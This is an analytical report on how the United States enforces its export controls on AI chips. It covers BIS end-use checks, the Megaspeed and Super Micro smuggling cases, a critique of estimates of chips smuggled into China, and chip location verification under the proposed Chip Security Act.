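The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of them. If there were 12 of these officers throughout the year, each did about 135 checks, or roughly one every two working days. That leaves little time to start and test dozens of servers at a large data centre. The total covers every kind of controlled product, and the report gives no separate figure for AI chips.

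Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before the goods shipped. These "pre-license checks" apply to buyers who need a licence, and most buyers of AI chips in Southeast Asia did not need one until November 2026. Under the new rule, an officer can visit the declared data centre while the servers are still with the seller. If the address has no building or no power supply, BIS can refuse the licence.

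How BIS chooses what to check may be a bigger problem than the number of officers it has. AI servers are concentrated among a few big buyers, and Company-1 and Megaspeed together reportedly bought about $7 billion of hardware. Three officers working only on AI chips, at half the usual pace, could make about 200 visits a year.

Two audits in 2026 found serious problems with how BIS selects checks and follows up on them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined the controls on Russia and Belarus. The problem is similar to chip smuggling because BIS was looking for goods that reached Russia through other countries. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One specialist looked back 12 months and another looked back five years, and none did a risk assessment to decide which shipments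 to check.

The auditors also looked at 94 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that BIS had rated "unverified", meaning an officer could not find the company or account for the goods. Specialists should have put every company involved on an internal watch list, but they left out 15 and took almost two years to add one of the others.

Even adding names to that list promptly would have done little to stop chip smuggling, because BIS uses it to flag licence applications, and a buyer in Malaysia who needed no licence would not have been flagged. Server makers can consult the public Unverified List, but BIS had added companies from only eight of the 94 checks. A seller could therefore find no entry for a customer whom an American officer had already been unable to locate.

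The second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 642 shipments for checks out of 9.3 million exports over five years, or about one in 14,600. This ratio is a poor measure of the chance of catching smuggled chips, because most exports are harmless and smugglers usually declare another destination. It is more worrying that 99 of the 642 checks remained open in the bureau's system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors.

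BIS agreed with both recommendations in the China audit and four of the six in the Russia audit. More staff may help, but the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. BIS's funded positions grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024.

### What Singapore asked the United States for

For at least four months in 2025, Singapore was investigating Megaspeed without knowing that the United States was too. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, says that the country first learned of the American interest on 24 June 2025, when BIS checked the company. Police interviewed Alice Huang the same day and impounded her passport.

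The two governments describe that day differently. The American departments say their agents carried out the check and the interview "in conjunction with" Singaporean officials. Singapore describes a voluntary check by BIS and a police interview for its own investigation. Both accounts can be true, but the American one suggests closer cooperation.

Singapore's police could not tell from local declarations where the servers had gone after Malaysia, so they asked other governments for records. They particularly wanted information about Super Micro, which they say gave limited cooperation. Police and prosecutors asked US authorities for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025, and from September the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. On 12 November 2026 the ministry said Singapore had still received only "limited information or assistance" about the company.

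One possible reason for the silence is that American investigators were already looking into people at Super Micro. Sharing evidence before the March 2026 indictment could have warned suspects, and American rules on grand jury secrecy limit what prosecutors can hand over. This explains the silence after March less well, because the main allegations were public by then.

The delay may have affected Singapore's case. Police found insufficient evidence against Huang and returned her passport on 26 February 2026, and she left the same day. The indictment in the Super Micro case, which prosecutors later linked to Megaspeed, became public three weeks later. It is unclear whether the American evidence would have changed the decision, because Singapore needed to prove Huang's part in a false declaration, not just that servers had reached China.

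American officials have not publicly answered the complaint. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not respond. The Justice Department pointed to its March announcement of the Super Micro charges. The joint statement of 16 November defended the American investigation but did not mention Singapore's requests.

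Singapore and the US agreed to keep talking. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, discussed the case with the US deputy secretary of state during a visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the agreement covers both the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations.

On 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said of Singapore's requests, "Not all of it was forthcoming." He also described plans for a mechanism to share information so that the United States could do its own enforcement (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

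The day before, the Commerce Department had moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. BIS is now likely to refuse any licence to supply them. The listing came 17 months after the check in Singapore, and in the meantime, according to trade records, Megaspeed had received 17,544 GB300 chips despite Nvidia's own ban. A listing in the summer of 2025 would have warned every supplier, including resellers that did not know of Nvidia's ban or chose to ignore it. Megaspeed would also have learned that it was under suspicion, but the visit by BIS had already made that clear.

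### What Malaysian officials said

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said on 10 November 2026 that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", Teoh reports. Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared either company. It said that visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were regular monitoring, and that it was asking customs whether any chips had been re-exported.

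Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia, and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. On 14 November the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, disclosed that police had been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit hub. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that he declined to say whether the police had found evidence.

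These statements are compatible if the police were investigating smuggling through Malaysia without treating Speedmatrix as a suspect. But Saifuddin also said that the trade ministry was leading the inquiry, which involves customs, the tax authority and the central bank. Johari was therefore speaking about a major chip importer while his own ministry was investigating where such chips had gone.

Singapore had asked Malaysia for information by March 2025, and Fortune reported that month that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor shipments of Nvidia chips. Neither was necessarily a formal request for legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for a particular case. Countries often won't use powers such as searches for a foreign case unless the conduct is also a crime under their own law, and breaking an American export rule may not be a crime in Malaysia.

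The Malaysian police face a similar problem. They are investigating under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act. If a company flew servers to China before the July 2025 permit rule, the police may be able to prove where the servers went but not that the company committed an offence.

### Following one server through three countries

No single country holds all the records needed to trace a server. Suppose a photograph from a data centre in Shenzhen shows a server's serial number. The server maker in California finds that the machine was one of 50 on a $14 million invoice to a company in Singapore. Singapore's police can obtain the end-user statement and the freight forwarder's packing list, which connects the serial numbers to an air waybill for a flight to Kuala Lumpur.

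Malaysian customs can find the import entry with the same waybill number. Two months later, another Malaysian company exported 6.5 tonnes of "computer components" to Hong Kong. That is about what 50 AI servers weigh, but many other goods would weigh the same. Bank records show that a company in Shenzhen paid the exporter $21 million a week before the flight. That is 50% more than the servers cost in Singapore, which is a plausible black-market price.

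Each record fills a gap left by the others. Without the serial number, investigators can't rule out that the server in Shenzhen came from a different sale. Without the Malaysian entries, they know who bought it and where it ended up, but not who moved it. The payment connects the buyer to the exporter, but on its own it could have been for something else. If one government doesn't share its records, the others may strongly suspect smuggling but lack the evidence to bring a case.

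American investigators could match export records with payments on their own in the ALX case because the exporter was in California. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025), said investigators build cases from paperwork, end-use checks and knowledge of how chips move through the supply chain. When the buyer is in Singapore and the exporter is in Malaysia, American investigators need much of that paperwork from two other governments.

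CNAS proposes collecting some of this information in advance by requiring companies to notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. In the example, BIS would already have the Singapore company on file as the owner of the 50 servers. The smugglers would not report the later sale, but an officer could ask the registered owner to show the servers without first requesting records from Singapore or Malaysia.

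## Estimating the smuggling nobody detected

The cases described so far are only those that somebody noticed, so analysts estimate the rest by extrapolating from them and from what dealers in China told reporters. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the amount in all the public allegations it had collected. It was 90% confident that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

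Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Its diversion estimate starts from chips that left the lawful supply chain, and its resale estimate starts from dealers selling them in China. Every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Both use Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the 90% interval.

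### From the known cases to a total

Epoch AI first listed the allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | AI chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Three dealers in news reports | 9,200 | 9,200 | 3% |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | 2% |
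| Operation Gatekeeper | 1,776 | 1,776 | under 1% |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 | under 1% |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | under 1% |
| Total, with two tiny cases | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The total is larger in H100e than in chips because Epoch AI assumes half of the Super Micro chips and 80% of Megaspeed's were B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. For Operation Gatekeeper, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips it believes reached China, citing the plea agreement. That is about a quarter of the 7,000 in court documents, but more than the one load of up to 480 chips whose journey to Hong Kong is documented.

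The core of the calculation is one line:

true total = alleged total × share that is accurate ÷ detection rate

Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, so Epoch AI adjusts for the share that is accurate. Its middle value for that share is 80%, with a range of 61% to 94%. Its middle value for the detection rate is about 25%, which would mean that for every smuggled chip in a known case, another three went unnoticed. These values give a total of about 902,000 H100e (282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25).

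Yet the median of Epoch AI's own diversion estimate is only 530,000, mainly because Epoch discounts individual cases before adjusting for undetected smuggling. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China, because prosecutors say most of them did but give a figure only for the $510 million from spring 2025. For Megaspeed, its range runs from none of the 50,000 chips to all of them. Using the midpoint of each range lowers the alleged total to about 191,000 H100e, and the result at a 25% detection rate to 612,000. The remaining difference probably comes from discounts on smaller cases and the shape of the simulated ranges.

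| Detection rate | Total from the full allegations | Total after discounting the two big cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 33% | 684,000 | 464,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

For detection rates from 10% to 80%, the last column covers nearly the same range as Epoch AI's 90% interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

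Epoch AI also gives two ranges for that rate, 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote, with almost the same median. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which is stronger than its simulation supports. The combined interval starts at 290,000, so the chance that the total is below 300,000 is slightly more than 5%.

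### Two cases with nine-tenths of the chips

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e. The calculation multiplies the listed amount by 0.8 and divides it by 0.25, so an error of one H100e in either entry changes the total by 3.2. If Nvidia is right that it found Megaspeed's missing hardware in Malaysian warehouses, and that entry is removed, the discounted estimate falls from 612,000 to 434,000. This also lowers the estimate of what other companies smuggled, even though the finding concerns only Megaspeed, because the method treats the known cases as a fixed share of the whole.

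The Super Micro entry of 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion may be somewhat too high. It implies a price of about $31,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server. Servers in the American prosecutions cost at least $35,000 per chip, and at that price $2.5 billion would have bought about 71,000 chips.

Epoch AI subtracted 86,000 chips from the 136,000 that Megaspeed reportedly imported. It quotes Bloomberg as writing that Nvidia had "cataloged" hardware equivalent to 86,000 chips across the sites. This sounds like a physical count, but a later summary of Bloomberg's reporting describes Nvidia's figure as a count of purchases. A physical count would be better evidence that chips were missing from the racks, though not that they had left Malaysia.

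When Epoch AI published its estimate, prosecutors had charged nobody with diverting chips for Megaspeed. In December 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice accused Shuwei Shao of conspiring to do so. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) adds that Shao allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed. The department describes Shao and Chang as fugitives. The charges concern Super Micro servers, so they do not establish what happened to the 50,000 chips.

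The new charges raise the possibility that Epoch AI counted some servers twice. It treated the two cases as separate because Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different companies with different suppliers. Bloomberg's identification of Company-1 as the Thai firm OBON supports the view that they are different companies, though Reuters could not immediately verify it (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). But the same servers could have passed through both companies. If the Super Micro chips included all the missing Megaspeed chips, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e.

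If Shao's companies bought and imported the servers in their own names, there may be no double counting. Megaspeed's alleged part in the smuggling would then be larger than its entry on the list, though it is unlikely to be as large as some headlines suggest. The headline of *Nvidia* (Kornaraki, 2026), a HuffPost Greece report, ties the whole $2.5 billion to Megaspeed, while the department describes Megaspeed as one customer among several.

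### Detection rates borrowed from other crimes

Epoch AI based its detection rate for chip smuggling partly on its estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these closer to chip smuggling than the drug trade is, because once investigators catch a repeat offender, they can find earlier deals in the records. The ALX Solutions case fits this reasoning, since investigators who started with one shipment found at least 20 earlier ones in export records.

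Choosing 33% over 25% lowers the discounted estimate by about 150,000 H100e, more than the whole Super Micro entry. Borrowing either figure is also a problem because a detection rate can mean the share of offenders caught or the share of goods found, and these can differ widely.

Suppose five large rings smuggle 40,000 chips each and 95 small ones smuggle 1,000 each, for a total of 295,000. Investigators catch four of the large rings and 16 of the small ones. That is only 20% of the rings, but those rings smuggled 176,000 chips, or about 60% of the total. An analyst who estimated the total by dividing 176,000 by 20% would get 880,000 chips, about three times the true number.

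Large smuggling schemes are probably easier to notice, though they can also pay for more elaborate deceptions. Officials noticed Company-1 within about two years despite the dummy servers.

At a 25% detection rate, the undetected part of the discounted estimate is about 459,000 H100e. Smuggling that much would take three more operations the size of the Super Micro case, or about 80 the size of Li Ming's. Eighty medium-sized buyers, spread over several server makers and countries, are more plausible than three more giant ones, because giant buyers would be hard to overlook and many dealers in China had chips to sell.

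The detection rate for any given year also rises over time as old cases become public. A tally of public cases made between the official hold on Company-1 in August 2025 and the indictment in March 2026 would have missed half of the alleged smuggling that Epoch AI now counts.

In a later example, the US Department of Justice announced in October 2026 the arrest of Greg Lui over alleged exports in 2023 and 2024. Adding his estimated 8,000 chips to the list and multiplying by 3.2 again would be a mistake. The chips moved from the undetected group to the detected one, which raised both the alleged total and the detection rate but not the number of chips smuggled.

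Cases like Lui's could eventually show which detection rate was right. If three-quarters of the smuggling before 2026 went unnoticed, cases from that period should keep surfacing for years. One case of 8,000 chips in the five months after Epoch AI's report is too little evidence to tell, since prosecutors often take more than two years to bring charges.

Tax agencies can measure evasion more directly by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, and Nvidia could similarly sample its sales records. If it drew 1,000 serial numbers at random and the owners could not produce 30 of the chips, about 3% of all chips would be missing, give or take one percentage point. Some of those would have been lawfully resold or scrapped, but the range would still be much narrower than Epoch AI's, whose highest figure is more than five times its lowest.

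### Counting dealers instead of diversions

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. It took most of its figures from CNAS, which had drawn on newspaper investigations. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, because fewer reporters had counted them. It assumed each dealer sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For the months in 2025 when the United States blocked sales of the H20, it raised the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 to cover sellers as large as Gate of the Era.

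Typical values within the 2024 ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, or 120,000 chips in the year. The total ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips with the lowest values to 1.8 million with the highest. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the typical estimate from 120,000 to about 146,000.

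The resale estimate for both years has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined it with the diversion estimate by averaging the simulated totals, giving diversion more weight. The combined estimate is 660,000, which is closer to the resale figure than to the diversion figure of 530,000 despite the weighting.

This happens because both estimates include a small chance of a very large total. Suppose two estimates can each be 1, 2 or 9 with equal probability. The median of each is 2, but the median of their average is 5, because a single 9 raises the average to at least 5. So part of the increase from 530,000 to 660,000 comes from the method of averaging rather than from additional evidence of smuggling.

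Averaging the two estimates also made the 90% interval narrower than either estimate's own. The narrower interval is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. If both relied on the same mistaken news story, for example, averaging would not correct the mistake.

### How much the two sides overlap

Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead of adding them, so a chip that appears in both is not counted twice. But if both estimates rely on the same cases, their agreement is weaker evidence. Five small cases appear on both lists, making up only 3% of the alleged diversion.

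The roughly 24,000 chips in the Financial Times report on dealers, which Epoch AI converts to 44,000 H100e, are harder to attribute. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro as a maker of servers popular on the black market, but it also named Dell and Asus. Some of the Super Micro machines may have come through Company-1 and others through small resellers.

Measuring the overlap between known diversion cases and the chips on sale could help estimate how much smuggling went undetected. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch is marked. If serial numbers linked 12,000 of the 24,000 chips on sale to known diversion cases, those cases would cover about half of the market. If they linked only 2,400, the known cases would cover about a tenth.

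This method would work best if the chips on sale were a fair sample of all smuggled chips. But the Financial Times found some very large dealers, whose stock was probably more likely than average to come from a large scheme that investigators later discovered, in which case the method would overstate the detection rate. It also requires serial numbers, which dealers in smuggled servers have little reason to give a reporter.

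### CNAS and ChinaTalk

In June 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers and re-export part of the stock.

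CNAS also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised quantities implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Several dealers may have advertised the same chips. The stock on one date can also understate a year's imports, because a dealer who sells out every month imports far more over the year than they hold at any one time.

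ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which appeared after the Super Micro charges of March 2026, estimated that 452,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025. This total combines CNAS's estimate of 140,000 for 2024 with 312,000 for 2025 from the paper's own simulation.

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | Taken from CNAS | 169,000 |
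| H100e, 2024 | 103,000, as Epoch AI converts it | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | No estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% interval, both years | No estimate | 193,500 to 1.345 million | 294,000 to 1.593 million |

ChinaTalk's 2024 figure in H100 equivalents (H100e) is probably too high because it counts each of CNAS's chips as one H100. According to Epoch AI, CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which have roughly a third of an H100's capacity. Correcting for this would lower ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

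Its interval for the two years combined runs from the sum of the yearly low ends to the sum of the yearly high ends. That is correct only if the errors in both years always go in the same direction. If the errors are partly independent, the figures are unlikely to be very low in both years or very high in both, so the interval should be narrower.

The three medians lie well within one another's ranges, but they are far from independent. ChinaTalk used CNAS's result for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's figures for the number of dealers and their sales. All three relied on many of the same newspaper investigations. When the Super Micro charges became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000, and those charges account for half of the alleged diversion Epoch AI counted.

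Nick Corvino made a more independent check for ChinaTalk by estimating China's total computing capacity from the amount needed to train and run the country's models. Corvino arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e, about the same as ChinaTalk's count of chips from every source, and compared notes with that count's author only afterwards. But this agreement is a weak check on the smuggling estimate, because smuggled chips are only 16% of the total and could be twice as numerous without taking it outside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The trade gap between Malaysia and China is also too small to confirm the estimate, since it would represent at most 142,000 chips on one route even if smuggling explained all of it.

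### What the range means in practice

Epoch AI compares its central estimate to the total computing capacity that xAI, a leading American AI laboratory, had at the end of 2025. The interval runs from less than half to nearly two and a half times xAI's capacity, a range of about 1.3 million H100e. Chinese buyers would have trouble using the smuggled chips together, as a single laboratory can use its own, because dealers sold them to many customers in lots of a few hundred or a few thousand.

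The range is also too wide to show how well the export controls worked. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had lawfully imported or made about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would then have supplied about 19% of the computing capacity inside the country at the low end, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about a million H100e.

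Global production figures are too imprecise to narrow the range of smuggling estimates. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how its chip ownership data handled Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated the world total by about one million H100 equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling to China.

Nvidia accepts that smuggling happens but argues that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a data centre without the company's support. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how much of the smuggled capacity is usable in large clusters and how easily other engineers can repair Nvidia's hardware. The estimates count all chips that reached China, including any that have since broken down.

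## Checking the location of the chips themselves

Estimates of undetected smuggling vary so widely partly because nobody routinely checks where exported chips are. A server can verify the identity of many recent AI chips over the internet, and the time a chip takes to reply shows how far from the server it could be at most. Congress may soon require exporters to use this or another check.

### How response time limits distance

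The method uses "landmarks", which are trusted servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and returns it. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and records how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so

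maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a landmark in Johor, in southern Malaysia, gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be no more than 1,500 km away.

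A slow reply is much weaker evidence. Congestion, a roundabout cable route and the time the chip needs to sign the number all add delay, so a chip in Johor might take 30 milliseconds to answer. That reply would show only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the landmark, which doesn't rule out Shenzhen. Repeating the query and keeping the fastest reply helps because the delay from congestion varies between queries.

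The 1,000 km circle around Johor also includes Singapore, Jakarta and Phuket, but a second landmark can narrow it. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in one millisecond, the chip is within 100 km of that city and cannot be in Singapore, about 300 km away. Landmarks close to China need very fast replies to rule out the mainland. One in Taipei, less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, would need a reply in under two milliseconds.

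*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method as much less precise than GPS, but precise enough for export controls and harder to falsify. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### What the method needs

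The check depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose instead to recognise each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. It is not yet known whether this would work for millions of chips.

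The landmarks would be cheap relative to the chip trade. IAPS estimates that the world would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 each per year, for an annual total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. The upper figure equals the cost of about 45 AI servers at the price in the Greg Lui case. Updating the chips' built-in software would add less than $1 million. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s using rented Google servers, so some landmarks may not need new equipment.

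Landmark servers also have to be trustworthy, because whoever controls one can falsify its measurements. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would otherwise be checking its own customers, as it did at Megaspeed.

A chip's location is useful only if someone knows where the chip should be. CSET therefore wants a single body to track each chip's intended location, even after several resales. Without such a register, a checker who received a reply from a chip in Johor could not tell whether it was in an authorised data centre or in a server that its owner had declared would be in Jakarta.

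Finally, the method works only when the chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot locate chips that are being shipped or stored. US authorities have tried to partly fill that gap by hiding location trackers in selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But a tracker follows the package, so repacking the chips can defeat it, and smugglers allegedly repacked the goods in several cases.

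### Combining several checks

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare six ways to confirm a chip's location that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. They rated the methods using their own judgement.

| Method | What happens | Effectiveness rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | An auditor traces a random sample of chips through contracts, waybills and delivery records | Low | Forged papers |
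| On-site inspection | Inspectors read serial numbers and test equipment | High | Cost and labour |
| Remote video inspection | Fixed cameras show the server rooms | Medium | Staged or synthetic video |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them to go | Medium | Staged or synthetic video |
| Random return request | The owner ships named chips to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours | High | Needs storage and trained staff at each post |
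| Response time | Landmarks query the chips | High | Blind until the chips are online |

In a walkthrough, the auditor might ask an employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Unplanned requests like these make it harder to play a prepared recording or generate a convincing fake with AI.

Return requests are a stronger check, because the auditor receives the chip itself. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. They cite a study of an American computing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s, where about 0.45% were replaced each year because of faults. But the method needs a central register of owners, and a dishonest owner might send back a different chip with a false label.

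Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining several checks because each can fail in a different way. Response-time checks would run continuously, video inspections would occasionally confirm the results, and inspectors would travel only to sites that were high-risk or where something looked wrong. Travelling inspectors need safeguards too. Avellar and Grunewald note that in the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

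They also draw a lesson from Iraq, where international nuclear inspectors concentrated on individual facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake if they looked only at the data centres that owners had declared.

CSET also favors combining response-time checks with physical inspections. It considers response-time checks more robust than either video inspections or having owners mail chips in, which Avellar and Grunewald rate highly. It warns that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention, and expects verification mainly to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs.

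### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that customers can use the free software to see where their chips are, monitor their condition and confirm their identity cryptographically. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was also developing a response-time feature that uses its own servers and would appear first on Blackwell chips. When Reuters asked, Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

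On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool then covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had reportedly acquired. Customers use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have. An auditor could find every enrolled chip in the right place but learn nothing about chips that aren't enrolled. Nvidia's incomplete list of Megaspeed's purchases had the same problem.

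The requirement also leaves out buyers that are not cloud companies, so a front company that claims to need servers for its own research would not have to install the software unless Nvidia extended the rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that the announcement was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. It came the day before Jensen Huang was due to appear before Congress.

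Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment, rather than the original bill's 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Exporters would also have to tell Commerce if a chip moved or turned up somewhere other than its licensed location, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*.

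Commerce would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and response-time signals as the options. If Commerce accepted attestations alone, it would again be relying on statements by the companies it was trying to check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but not random or short-notice ones. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the Super Micro case supports the objection.

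On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December. If the Act passes that month with the one-year deadline, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027.

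BIS can act sooner by making a location check a condition of an export licence. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* reports that an earlier BIS rule listed response-time verification as one possible mechanism. Under the November 2026 rule, far more exporters will be applying for licences. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly install Nvidia's software if that helped its customers get approval.

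### Objections from industry and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software are good evidence that the basic method is possible, but neither shows how well it works against a buyer who is trying to cheat.

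Security is a more serious concern. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) describes how China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches. A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a number and send it back.

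The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids" such features. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence (a feature that disables a chip outside a set area), so a manufacturer could still add one for other reasons. Any new software that answers messages from outside also needs careful testing, because it gives attackers another target to probe.

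A response-time check reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about the data it is processing. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including information on the chips' condition. A bank or hospital could reasonably accept the response-time check but object to Fleet Intelligence on privacy grounds, so a legal requirement would be easier to defend if it covered only identity and location.

The cost estimates above leave out investigations of alarms. At the replacement rate in the American study, about 450 of every 100,000 chips would stop responding each year because they were replaced. BIS carried out only 1,840 end-use checks of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, so it could not visit a site each time a chip stopped responding. It would have to look for groups, such as 400 chips that stopped responding at one address in the same week.

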